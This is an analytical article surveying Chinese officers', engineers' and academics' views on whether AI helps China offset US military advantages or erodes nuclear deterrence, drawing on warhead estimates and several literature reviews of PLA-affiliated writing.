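# Chinese views on whether AI offsets US military advantages or undermines deterrence

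## Deterrence, the US lead and the terms of the debate

Chinese military officers, engineers and academics disagree about how artificial intelligence will affect the balance of power between China and the United States. Some expect it to help China offset American advantages in finding targets, striking them from long range and making decisions quickly. Others warn that it could expose China's nuclear missiles to attack, shorten the time leaders have to think and drive an arms race. Many writers hold both views.

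Holding both views is less odd than it sounds, because they mostly concern different kinds of war. The argument that AI could offset US advantages is mostly about conventional war, especially one over Taiwan, in which China would have to keep a stronger opponent at a distance. Fears that AI could undermine deterrence are mostly about nuclear weapons, since China has the smaller force and needs enough of it to survive an attack.

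### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker's likely losses too high. Conventional deterrence does this with non-nuclear forces. For example, an admiral who expects to lose an aircraft carrier may keep it out of range. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides this capability because it would survive an attack that destroyed its home port. A second strike depends on how many weapons the enemy would fail to find and destroy, so nuclear planners worry about technology that makes weapons easier to find. A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities or economy.

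Two countries are mutually vulnerable when each can devastate the other even after being attacked, as the United States and the Soviet Union could in the later part of the Cold War. Whether this is true of the United States and China is disputed. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, the Chinese arms-control specialist Li Bin describes one American camp that regards China's ability to retaliate as a fact and another that refuses to accept it, partly out of fear that a China secure against nuclear attack would take more risks with its conventional forces.

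Missile defence makes the question more pressing, because American interceptors would only have to stop the warheads that survived a first strike. If, hypothetically, a first strike destroyed 270 of 300 warheads, a defence far too thin to stop a full attack might stop the remaining 30. Li writes that this prospect makes missile defence the American programme that most alarms Chinese experts.

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first or escalate during a confrontation. If two states each keep their missiles at a few known sites, each knows in a crisis that waiting could mean losing its whole force, so each has a reason to fire early even if neither wants a war. One response is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. This avoids losing the missiles, but it depends on the sensors being right.

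Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels pressure to build more or better weapons for fear that the other side will. It fails when one country builds interceptors, its rival adds warheads to get past them, and the first country then uses the new warheads to justify more interceptors. Chinese scholars criticised Golden Dome, the missile-defence system the Trump administration announced in 2025, for undermining stability. One of them, Guo Xiaobing, pointed out that Washington had never before openly aimed its strategic missile defences at peer or near-peer competitors.

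Strategic stability covers both conditions, but Chinese authors do not all use the term the same way. Li distinguishes two schools. The holistic school uses it to mean the overall steadiness of relations between states. The narrower school, to which he belongs, uses it to mean low incentives to launch nuclear attacks or race for arms. The holistic usage has more influence among international-relations scholars and diplomats, while technical experts and some military scholars prefer the narrow one. The narrow sense applies here. When a Chinese author writes that AI "harms strategic stability", the author may be referring to the survival of missiles or to something as broad as mistrust between two governments.

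### The nuclear forces today

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. They work for the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks arsenals through satellite images, official statements and footage of parades. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, gives the same total, up from about 290 in 2019, and attributes the growth chiefly to worry about whether the force would survive an attack. The U.S. Department of Defense, in its latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and noted that production had slowed.

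These figures support one another less than they seem to. Kristensen and colleagues can match the official American number only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, which assumes that China has already made warheads for missiles it is still fielding.

News accounts often set the 620 against about 1,800 American warheads, as does Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. The comparison mixes two kinds of count. The Chinese figure is a whole stockpile, while the American one covers only warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running tally with figures for 2026, allow a like-for-like comparison:

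| Warheads (estimates) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,770 | 34 |
| In reserve | 1,930 | 586 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 0 |

The United States has about six times as many warheads as China in its stockpile and about fifty times as many deployed, though the figure of 34 for China's deployed warheads is uncertain. China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. Some US officials say that Chinese submarines carry armed missiles on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

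The most visible change is on land, where China has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields since 2020. The U.S. Department of Defense judges that more than 100 probably now hold missiles. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists watches the same fields by satellite and has not found enough evidence to corroborate this. The department's judgement may rest on intercepted communications or human informants.

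The U.S. Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the forecast appears simply to extend the growth from 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. Going from 620 to 1,000 in four years would take about 95 new warheads a year, roughly twice the average since 2019 on Zhang's figures. American forecasts of China's arsenal have a mixed record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted only somewhat over 200. The Pentagon's annual reports have not repeated a later projection of 1,500 by 2035 since 2022. Korda nonetheless calls 1,000 by 2030 "increasingly plausible", and the silos are a reason to take the forecast seriously. With 1,000 warheads, China would still have far fewer than the United States.

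### What Chinese writers want to offset

Offsetting an opponent's advantage means cancelling it by other means instead of matching it weapon for weapon. The first American advantage at issue is sensing, the use of satellites, aircraft, ships and underwater equipment to locate forces. Li explains in his Brookings essay that the United States has improved its ability to detect Chinese nuclear submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and is trying to develop ways to monitor truck-mounted missiles from space.

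Sensing matters most in combination with long-range precision strike. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation that follows Chinese military writing, cites Zhang Yan, a scholar at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party. Zhang argues that better guidance and information networks have made it possible to threaten nuclear forces with conventional weapons. If so, conventional and nuclear deterrence cannot be debated separately, because an American missile with a conventional warhead might blunt an attack on a carrier or destroy a Chinese nuclear launcher.

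Networked command connects sensors to weapons, so a satellite's sighting can reach a ship or bomber in time to be useful. This speeds up the repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that soldiers call the OODA loop. A network also has weak points, because it stops working without its key nodes, which are the bases, carriers, command centres, radars and aircraft. The PLA's core operational concept, multi-domain precision warfare, focuses on these nodes. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Chinese forces would use big data and AI to find weak points in the American system and then strike them with whatever forces are best placed.

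Advanced chips are a different sort of advantage because they are used in data centres and factories as well as in weapons. Training a large AI model takes many of them. The U.S. Department of Defense found that China trailed the West in the most advanced graphics processors through 2024, although Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Stanciuc reports that Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told *The New York Times* that the chip lead adds to Chinese worries about American military AI.

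China has such capabilities too. By the end of 2024 it had more than 500 satellites able to gather intelligence, and American officials thought its missiles and aircraft could probably strike effectively out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. The American lead is uneven, and geography puts the United States at a disadvantage in waters near China.

### From the Third Offset to intelligentized warfare

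The term "offset" comes from American defence strategy. In 2014 the Pentagon launched its Third Offset strategy to regain an edge over China and Russia through learning machines, teams of humans and robots, and networked autonomous weapons. The first offset was nuclear weapons, and the second was stealth, precision strike and the networks that guide it. In a study for the Hoover Institution, Elsa Kania found that PLA strategists followed the Third Offset closely from the start and that it intensified their own search for new military technology. The Pentagon had acted because Chinese and Russian networks and long-range defences were improving, so each side was reacting to the other before AI had given either much of an advantage.

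AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The result interested people who train commanders because Go rewards long-term planning and judgement about positions too numerous to calculate. The Joint Staff Department of China's Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, saw the 2016 match as evidence of what AI could do for operational command, war-gaming and decision-making. Kania also thinks the match helped bring about strong state support for AI by suggesting that Western AI was ahead.

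That support became the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The national plan covers far more than weapons. That October, Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the party congress to speed up "military intelligentization".

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese term for war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. In Chinese military thought, it follows "informatized" warfare, which is built on digital networks and followed mechanization. The writers Kania studied also apply the term to logistics, early warning, training and the organisation of units. Some expect "intelligence dominance" to decide future wars much as command of the air decided earlier ones.

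In 2020 the party added intelligentization to its guidelines for modernizing the PLA, as documented in sources that Stokes (2024) gathered for testimony to a US congressional commission. According to Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), the PLA is to pursue informatization and intelligentization side by side for its 2027 centenary goal, and the next milestone is 2035. Intelligentization is an official goal, but the U.S. Department of Defense reports that the PLA is still developing the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized war, which leaves a lot of room for writing about what the term should mean.

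### Who writes, and with what authority

Much of that writing comes from PLA academies. The Academy of Military Science in Beijing is the PLA's leading research institute, the National Defense University educates senior officers, and the National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and runs a school of intelligence science. Engineers at defence companies also write on the subject. One of the largest of these companies is China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned conglomerate that has tested drone swarms and set up a laboratory for intelligent command systems with the internet company Baidu.

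Most of the specialists in international relations and arms control come from civilian universities and state-linked policy institutes, though civilian and military work are not sharply separated. Tsinghua University in Beijing has a centre for international security whose scholars discuss the risks of AI with foreigners. The university has also been building a military AI laboratory with support from the Central Military Commission.

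Chinese authors' professional fields tend to shape what they ask about military AI. Among the works that Yuan cites, a 2026 article in the journal *Command Control & Simulation* analyses how AI can improve the OODA loop, while a 2025 article in *Global Review*, an international-affairs journal, examines how American military AI affects stability between China and the United States. The pattern is loose, however, since one of the warnings about nuclear forces that Yuan cites appeared in the technical journal *Cruise Missiles* in 2020.

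Articles by these people are not official policy, even when the author is a military officer. The party leadership and the Central Military Commission set policy through congress reports, white papers and internal directives. The most important directives, the military strategic guidelines, are secret, so officers who know them cannot quote them and foreign readers cannot check an article against them. PLA scholars are also paid to propose, criticise and teach. An essay urging the PLA to adopt a system may mean that the PLA has already decided to buy it, or that the author is still trying to persuade decision-makers.

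Many articles are about the United States. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let Washington cut the time for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, a claim that Stanciuc takes from *The New York Times*. This is evidence of what the two researchers think Americans could do, but not of how American command works or how fast China intends to decide.

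China's official position appears in documents such as the white paper on arms control of 27 November 2025, in which the government repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" (Liang 2026). But official texts leave out a good deal. Kristensen and colleagues note that Beijing has barely acknowledged its three new silo fields. This reticence gives Chinese scholars good reason to write about other countries' forces instead.

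Some Chinese sources are also more authoritative than others. The Joint Staff Department's commentary on AlphaGo appeared under the name of a body that helps run the armed forces, so it carries more weight than a lecturer's essay in a technical journal. A single article from a less senior source is weak evidence of anything except its author's opinion, so foreign researchers have turned to surveys of Chinese writing, some covering a hundred articles or more.

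## How Chinese opinion divides, and how we know

Four of these surveys bear most directly on whether AI offsets American military advantages or undermines deterrence. The earliest is Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), written for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It sorts Chinese authors' arguments by the effects they expected AI to have on military capabilities and strategic stability. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, translated passages from Chinese specialists for the European Leadership Network, a policy group. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, asked how far the United States shapes Chinese thinking on military AI. In November 2026 Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of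 *The New York Times*, published a review of recent Chinese studies, which Stanciuc summarises.

| Review | Texts | How the reviewer chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | 58 journal articles, 2016–2020 | Articles on AI and future weapons by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities |
| Zeng | 140 journal articles, 1988–2022 | Every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title |
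| Su and Yuan | Official papers and dozens of expert writings, to 2023 | Passages that illustrate each position; by their own description "not exhaustive" |
| Buckley, in Stanciuc's account | More than 100 recent studies | No rule given |

Zeng's rule is mechanical enough that anyone with access to the database can repeat the search. Su and Yuan picked quotations to show the range of argument, so their paper is evidence that a view exists, but not of how many people hold it. The same caution applies to Buckley's review.

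### Hope and worry in the same articles

The writers Fedasiuk sampled expected AI to make armed forces better at detecting, targeting and striking an enemy. They placed most of their hopes in intelligent munitions, drones and software that sifts surveillance data. They also thought machine learning could make it cheaper to deploy forces or signal resolve with them.

Yet authors in the sample also seemed to believe that AI would undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. They most often argued that it could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. The American systems that worried them most were the AGM-158C, an anti-ship missile with AI-assisted guidance; programs that find and exploit flaws in computer networks; and software for decision support and training. None of these is a nuclear weapon,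 and the missile belongs to a class of intelligent munitions that the authors were optimistic about.

The 58 articles could produce both findings even if different authors wrote the hopeful and the worried ones. Single passages that express both attitudes are better evidence that the two go together, and Su and Yuan translate several. In one, the author describes AI-assisted nuclear intelligence as the only way for the major nuclear powers to gain an advantage in that field, then warns that it could erode deterrence by changing the balance between attack and defence. In another, the author expects autonomous systems both to help a nuclear command network withstand cyberattacks and to help an attacker reach warheads, launchers and command systems. In more recent work, Stanciuc reports both the fear that American AI could find China's missiles and Chinese tests of AI to help those missiles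 evade defences.

Dividing Chinese writers into optimists and pessimists is partly a simplification, because many are optimistic about weapons but pessimistic about stability. They disagree over narrower questions.

Su and Yuan found that Chinese authors disagree about whether AI makes nuclear deterrence less stable. Some think better situational awareness would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Others expect the country with better AI to gain an edge that casts doubt on its rival's second-strike capability. Sceptics think AI will transform conventional war but not greatly change whether the major powers' nuclear weapons would survive an attack, at least in the near term. They can therefore be enthusiastic about using AI to offset American power without worrying much about deterrence.

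Fedasiuk found a prevailing belief that AI harms stability, while Su and Yuan found that opinion was divided. Both findings can be true if those who disagree with the prevailing belief are a minority, but a selection of quotations cannot show whether they are.

Chinese authors also disagree about whether AI is ready. In the journal *Military Digest* in 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo criticised colleagues who exaggerate what AI can do. They warned that introducing it hastily could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Zeng found few other articles as cautious. There is more agreement about control of nuclear weapons. According to Su and Yuan, unofficial writing shows a general consensus that AI should only assist at the strategic level and that humans should make the final decision.

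### Measuring China against the United States

Of the 140 articles in Zeng's sample, 90 mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. This focus goes back to the earliest article, from 1988, in which Qian Xiaojiang described American progress in decision-support software and told Chinese readers to "have some sense of urgency". Few people in the Chinese defence community took up the subject again until 2015. Interest then grew quickly after the Third Offset and AlphaGo.

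Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University co-wrote the most cited article in the sample. In another article, Hu argued that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in earlier stages of military modernization. An army can catch up in mechanization by replacing its equipment and in informatization by putting in the time, Hu wrote, but a country that falls behind in intelligentization may never catch up, because war may come first. Most of the articles urge China to act quickly to close the gap with the United States, not to overtake it. Some authors think China also trails Russia and Israel in the practical use of military AI.

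These writers admire the United States as well as fear it. The White House published two reports on AI policy in 2016, and many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. Foreign analysts noticed that China's 2017 plan closely resembled these reports in both its broad objectives and its policy details.

A rival's published plans are an imperfect guide to its capabilities because they describe what its government hopes to have. Fedasiuk found that Chinese experts tended to credit the US military with more AI capability than open reporting supported, sometimes by citing outdated or inaccurate projections. Fedasiuk compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles although the United States led.

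Such errors can arise from relying on sentences like one that Zeng quotes as typical. In a 2020 article in *Military Digest*, Ji and Zhang wrote that in 2016 the US military proposed the Third Offset and released a national AI research plan and an unmanned-systems roadmap for 2009 to 2034. In fact, the Third Offset dates from 2014, the roadmap dates from 2009, and the research plan came from the White House, not the military.

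The finding of overestimation warrants caution today for two reasons. Fedasiuk compared the Chinese estimates with open reporting, which leaves out secret American programmes, so some of the estimates may have been more accurate than they appeared. The finding is also six years old. Yuan describes AI in 2026 as deeply integrated into military systems, citing the American and Israeli strikes on Iran as an example. A description of American forces that was exaggerated in 2019 might be roughly accurate now.

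Chinese authors also have a motive to exaggerate how far China lags behind the United States. Fedasiuk found that Chinese experts frequently cite the gap to justify faster research and more investment. Many of them work for institutions that would receive the money. The same thing happens in reverse in Washington, where Zeng notes a popular story that China is winning the AI race. In 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief said China had already won.

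Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that widening gaps in perception, more than deliberate design, increasingly shape nuclear relations between China and the United States (Zhao 2026, in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*). A Chinese planner who believes that American AI can find mobile launchers has a reason to ask for more launchers, even if the belief is wrong.

### Officers, engineers and academics

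The surveys offer little evidence that Chinese opinion divides by profession, with engineers promoting the technology, officers wanting it and academics worrying about it. In summarising the findings, Fedasiuk treats all three professions as one group of "Chinese experts", and Zeng writes of a single "Chinese strategic community".

The groups are also too small for fine comparisons. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 59 articles on the obstacles to Chinese military AI and sorts them by the authors' employers. PLA personnel wrote 20 of them, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 came from authors at ministries or other companies, or gave no affiliation. With only 12 articles by academics, a single article changes that group's result by about eight percentage points.

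Individual cases suggest that people in different professions share the main opinions. Wang Li, who works for China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI. Hu, at a military university, had made a similar argument. Worry is just as widespread. The 90-second estimate for an American nuclear decision came from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's international security centre, told Buckley that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Su and Yuan found support for human control among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers.

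### What the samples miss

Zeng's search rule is easy to repeat, but it misses relevant work. Yuan cites three articles from 2019 to 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons, nuclear combat systems and the risk of nuclear war. All three have "intelligent" in their Chinese titles, but none has "military", so Zeng's rule would exclude them. Two are among Yuan's sources for the fear that AI could weaken second-strike forces. The rule therefore probably makes Chinese writing look more enthusiastic than it is. Zeng says the writing is also enthusiastic because people who choose to write about military AI usually believe in its potential.

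All the samples are small compared with the literature. Bresnick estimates that Chinese strategists and defence academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles on AI and related technologies in war.

Some of the evidence is also old. Fedasiuk's articles end in 2020 and Zeng's in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so neither sample can show what Chinese officers think of today's language models and software agents. Buckley's sample is recent, and Yuan's brief covers work from 2025 and 2026, including an article on how generative AI could be used in war. But neither counts how many people hold each view. One of Yuan's central statements is that Beijing sees American military AI as harming crisis stability and spurring arms racing, but the footnote for it reads only "Chinese sources here".

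Comparing old samples with new ones is harder still because the rules for authors have changed. In February 2025 China's internet regulator issued measures that forbid people to publish undisclosed material online about weapons tests, exercises, deployments and unit capabilities. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, argues that authoritative PLA sources are drying up and that recent articles are often vague about wartime use or full of political jargon. If someone surveyed articles from 2026 and found less discussion of Chinese weapons than Fedasiuk did, the cause might be the new rules rather than a change in Chinese opinion.

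Authors also censor themselves, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. Bresnick therefore counted recommendations as indirect evidence of weakness. When an author urges China to develop better sensors, for example, Bresnick infers that the existing ones fall short. This is a sensible way to read cautious authors, but it will sometimes mislead, since armed forces want better sensors even when their existing ones are adequate.

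Secrecy about China's own forces is another reason the literature deals more with the United States. Su and Yuan note that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command remains focused on competitors. Publicly available articles are therefore a much better guide to what Chinese specialists fear from American AI than to what China is doing with its own.

Some of the fears come partly from Western scholarship. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose list of nuclear uses for AI follows a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. Chinese and American authors who give the same warning may therefore not have reached it independently.

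Translation can also change the impression a statement gives. A general's slogan about AI, 弯道超车, literally means "overtaking on a bend". Su and Yuan translate it as "change paradigms", while Yuan's later brief uses "overtake on the curve", which sounds much more competitive.

Fedasiuk nonetheless makes a good case for reading the journals. High-level plans are a poor guide to what engineers are developing, and sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Bresnick points out that journal contributors write mainly for other Chinese defence experts, so they have little reason to deliberately misrepresent a technology.

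The content of the articles suggests that they were not meant to impress Washington, since a government with that aim would be unlikely to publicize the problems they describe. Authors in Fedasiuk's sample worried that an enemy could fool AI systems with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model misclassify them. The study also found that Chinese engineers were short of data, computing power and trained technical staff. A laboratory seeking funds might publicize such problems, so the articles are more reliable on what the problems are than on how urgently China needs to spend money on them.

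## Whether AI lets a latecomer catch up

Despite these shortages, many Chinese writers think AI gives the PLA its best chance in decades to close the gap with the United States. They reason that much of a leading power's advantage lies in equipment, training and habits that suit the existing way of fighting. If a new technology makes these less useful, the gap narrows, and the follower has less invested in old equipment.

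A technology that outclasses older weapons helps a latecomer catch up only if the latecomer can then build or learn faster than the leader. In the naval race before the First World War, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own large fleet, so Germany then had to match only the new ships. But Britain had the larger shipbuilding industry, and it still led in dreadnoughts when war began in 1914.

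*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) found that the PLA had failed to keep pace with the United States in military information technology, but that its strategists saw AI as a field in which the United States had no decisive advantage and might never gain one. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) reports that Chinese theorists described a rare chance for "leapfrog development". Hsieh, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, calls this a "window of opportunity" for China to close a generational gap and perhaps develop tactics that change the rules of war.

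Kania pointed to state planning, a large pool of potential talent and an abundance of data as reasons China might learn faster. The 2017 national plan aimed for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. Forecasters expected China to hold 20 per cent of the world's data by 2020 and 30 per cent by 2030. But skilled people were scarcer. LinkedIn counted 50,000 people working in AI in China in early 2017, against 850,000 in the United States, although it probably missed many Chinese workers who did not use the site.

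The claim about old equipment fits China less well, because China's large military also has plenty of ageing equipment. In 2017 Xi was still telling the PLA to achieve basic mechanization by 2020, and some of the writers Bresnick reviewed expected parts of the force to depend on expensive, fragile data links for some time.

### "Overtaking on the curve"

The slogan for the latecomer argument is 弯道超车, "overtaking on the curve", where the curve is a change in technology. Kania explains that the phrase can also mean making rapid progress by cutting tightly around a corner.

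The phrase "overtake on the curve" appeared in Chinese military writing before China had a national plan for AI. On 30 June 2016, the armed forces' newspaper *PLA Daily* used it in a headline about defence science and technology generally. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, applied it to AI. Bresnick cites a report by the state broadcaster CCTV from 22 October 2017, four days after Xi's speech to the party congress. According to its headline, Liu called military intelligentization a strategic opportunity for the PLA to overtake on the curve.

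Xi has also used the phrase, according to Arcesati and Creemers in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, but about the industrial revolution that AI would bring. They do not identify the speech. Yuan connects the phrase with the armed forces, writing that intelligentization is a top priority for Xi and is expected to let the PLA overtake the United States. Liu, whose job was to promote new technology, is still the clearest authority for the military slogan.

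In his version, Liu also warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Kania found that the PLA feared a second generational gap, like the one information technology had opened, and even a "technological surprise attack".

### Hu Xiaofeng's warning

Hu Xiaofeng takes the most pessimistic view of such a gap, warning in a 2016 article that a country behind in intelligentization may never catch up. In the same article, which Zeng partly translates in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Hu also cautions against being "eager for quick success", so Hu was not calling for speed above all else.

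Hu is influential. Xi personally signed an order awarding him a military merit citation, according to the translator's introduction to Rong and Hu's *PLA Daily* article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

Hu argues that the gap is permanent because war may come before the follower has caught up. This is the weak point in the argument, because the same is true of any military weakness, such as a shortage of tanks. AI would be different in kind only if an early lead made the next advance easier for the leader than for everyone else.

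Events since 2016 give some reason to doubt this. In a separate article, *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) describes how ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground, and how the technical success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then reshaped the competition. China was late to one important advance but became competitive again within a few years. This is somewhat reassuring for a latecomer in peacetime, but not if a war begins before it has caught up.

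The hopeful and the anxious arguments still support much the same policy. Both imply that China should move quickly, either to use an opening that may be brief or to avoid a gap that could become permanent. This helps explain why Chinese articles that discuss only catching up can sound as urgent as those that predict China will overtake the United States.

### Objections from Chinese authors

Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring disorder, argue that new military theories and reforms would be useless, or even harmful, if they rested on "a vague understanding of AI prospects and maximized imagination". A military that reorganises around technology that does not yet work can lose its old capability without gaining a new one, which is most dangerous for the weaker side.

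AI also depends on informatization, the stage of modernization that came before it, because an army cannot train a model on records that it keeps only on paper. China therefore cannot simply skip the stage at which it was behind, the way a country can skip copper telephone lines and go straight to mobile phones. Kania noted that informatization had left the PLA with more data than it could process well, and AI might help with that, so it makes sense to pursue both at once.

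Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism and communication at the Central University for Nationalities, and Yao Haolong, a master's student at Huaqiao University, reject the idea that AI favours latecomers. They wrote their paper, *A Reshaped World?*, after the release of ChatGPT, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington translated it into English.

Huang and Yao argue that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, needs long investment in training and infrastructure. They say a breakthrough in algorithms or computing power then speeds up the leader's work in other fields, while latecomers follow the research paths the leader has set. They call this 一步快、步步快, literally "one step fast, every step fast", and expect a winner-take-all outcome. They conclude that other countries, especially those facing restrictions on chip imports, will find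 it difficult to overtake the leader.

This supplies the mechanism missing from Hu's argument, though Huang and Yao were writing mainly about industry and the world economy. Arcesati and Creemers say such pessimism has become more common in China since Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips. But the history recounted in CSIS's translation does not entirely support the conclusion. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design, and Google then had to rush out a rival to ChatGPT. Google lost its lead partly because others could read about the transformer and use it. But unlike Chinese companies, OpenAI could buy as many chips as it could afford.

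### The obstacles that Chinese specialists describe

Bresnick's review is the most detailed account of what Chinese specialists thought was holding the PLA back. Bresnick searched the academic database that Zeng also used, as it stood on 30 March 2023, for articles from 2020 to 2022. Their titles or abstracts had to pair AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant results, Bresnick read 130 articles in full and found that 59, or 45 per cent, discussed barriers to military AI. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

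For each article, Bresnick recorded the authors' concerns, the difficulties they expected and their recommendations. The obstacles fell into seven groups:

| Obstacle | Problems the authors described | Remedies they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Models are hard to explain, predict and control, and cope badly with unfamiliar conditions | Caution in military use; more work on explaining models' outputs |
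| Data | Little combat data; some records only on paper; poor sharing between services | Simulated data, learning from small samples, help from commercial firms |
| Network security | An enemy could corrupt training data, alter algorithms or seize control of systems | Resilient networks that check every user and device |
| Sensors | Quality well below the best foreign products; weak underwater sensing | State funding; large numbers of sensors to make up for quality |
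| Communications | Slow links that an enemy can jam, especially for drones and underwater craft | 5G, networks that reorganise themselves, more autonomy |
| Standards | Separate development of systems that then do not work together | Common standards for data, algorithms and equipment |
| Testing | No way to try every situation; high costs; no agreed measures | Standard datasets, simulations and dedicated test sites |

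Bresnick thinks the American military has similar problems with trust, network security and communications. Those problems could delay military AI in both countries without changing which one is ahead. Data, sensors, standards and testing may matter more for the comparison, because the authors described particular Chinese weaknesses in those areas.

The articles undermine one of the main reasons for expecting China to catch up, its abundance of data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training weapons. Data from the hundreds of millions of people who use Chinese shopping apps does not make up for that. Exercises are less intense than combat, and a model that performs well in exercises may fail in combat. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still wrote some data on paper and seldom digitized it. Kania had warned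 in 2017 that the PLA might struggle to collect and share data on its own forces and those of potential enemies.

A few of the complaints deserve less weight. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. The claim that Chinese companies would find it "impossible" to obtain the best foreign sensor technology came from the vice chairman of a sensor industry association, who went on to ask for government support for the industry. The complaints about paper records are more convincing, since an officer has little to gain from inventing them.

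The review cannot show how much these problems limited the PLA, because many authors worked outside the armed forces and even those inside might not have known about secret projects. The articles also described shortages of skilled personnel and unsettled ideas about how to fight with AI, but Bresnick left these obstacles out.

### What has changed since 2022

Nearly all the articles appeared before 7 October 2022, when the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China. Only a few mentioned the need for domestic semiconductors. A similar review today would probably discuss chips much more. The sample also ends a month after ChatGPT's release, too early for specialists to have studied what large language models could do for the PLA.

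RAND (2026), an American research organisation, has since analysed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. According to the study's subtitle, integration is the key to China's "intelligentization" goals. This suggests that the problem of joining systems together, which is behind many of the complaints about data, networks and standards, still mattered after language models had improved.

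Bresnick's emphasis has also changed. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026), published in March with the subtitle "The PLA's Tech Strategy Is Working", examines China's rapid push to bring AI into its armed forces. Two months later, Yuan similarly judged that China had yet to overtake the United States in military AI but was rapidly narrowing the gap. Yuan credits support from the top leadership, research funding, links between civilian and military technology, and continued access to foreign components despite export controls. These are good reasons to expect progress, but they do not show how much of the gap remains.

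The PLA's purchases provide more direct evidence. Researchers at CSET have examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals and 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contract awards, all from 2023 and 2024. Yuan lists requests for software to support commanders' decisions, tools for choosing targets in the air, at sea and in space, programs that combine information from public texts, and AI for cyber operations and jamming.

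The PLA is therefore spending money on the technology that its academics write about. A request for proposals shows what the PLA wants and often what it lacks, but even a contract award doesn't show that the product works in combat. Public notices also leave out secret purchases, which might include the most advanced systems.

In commercial AI, China is close behind in models but short of advanced chips. The strongest public models are American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. So far, the American lead has not kept China from staying close. But a model that anyone can download gives China no exclusive military advantage. Leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released.

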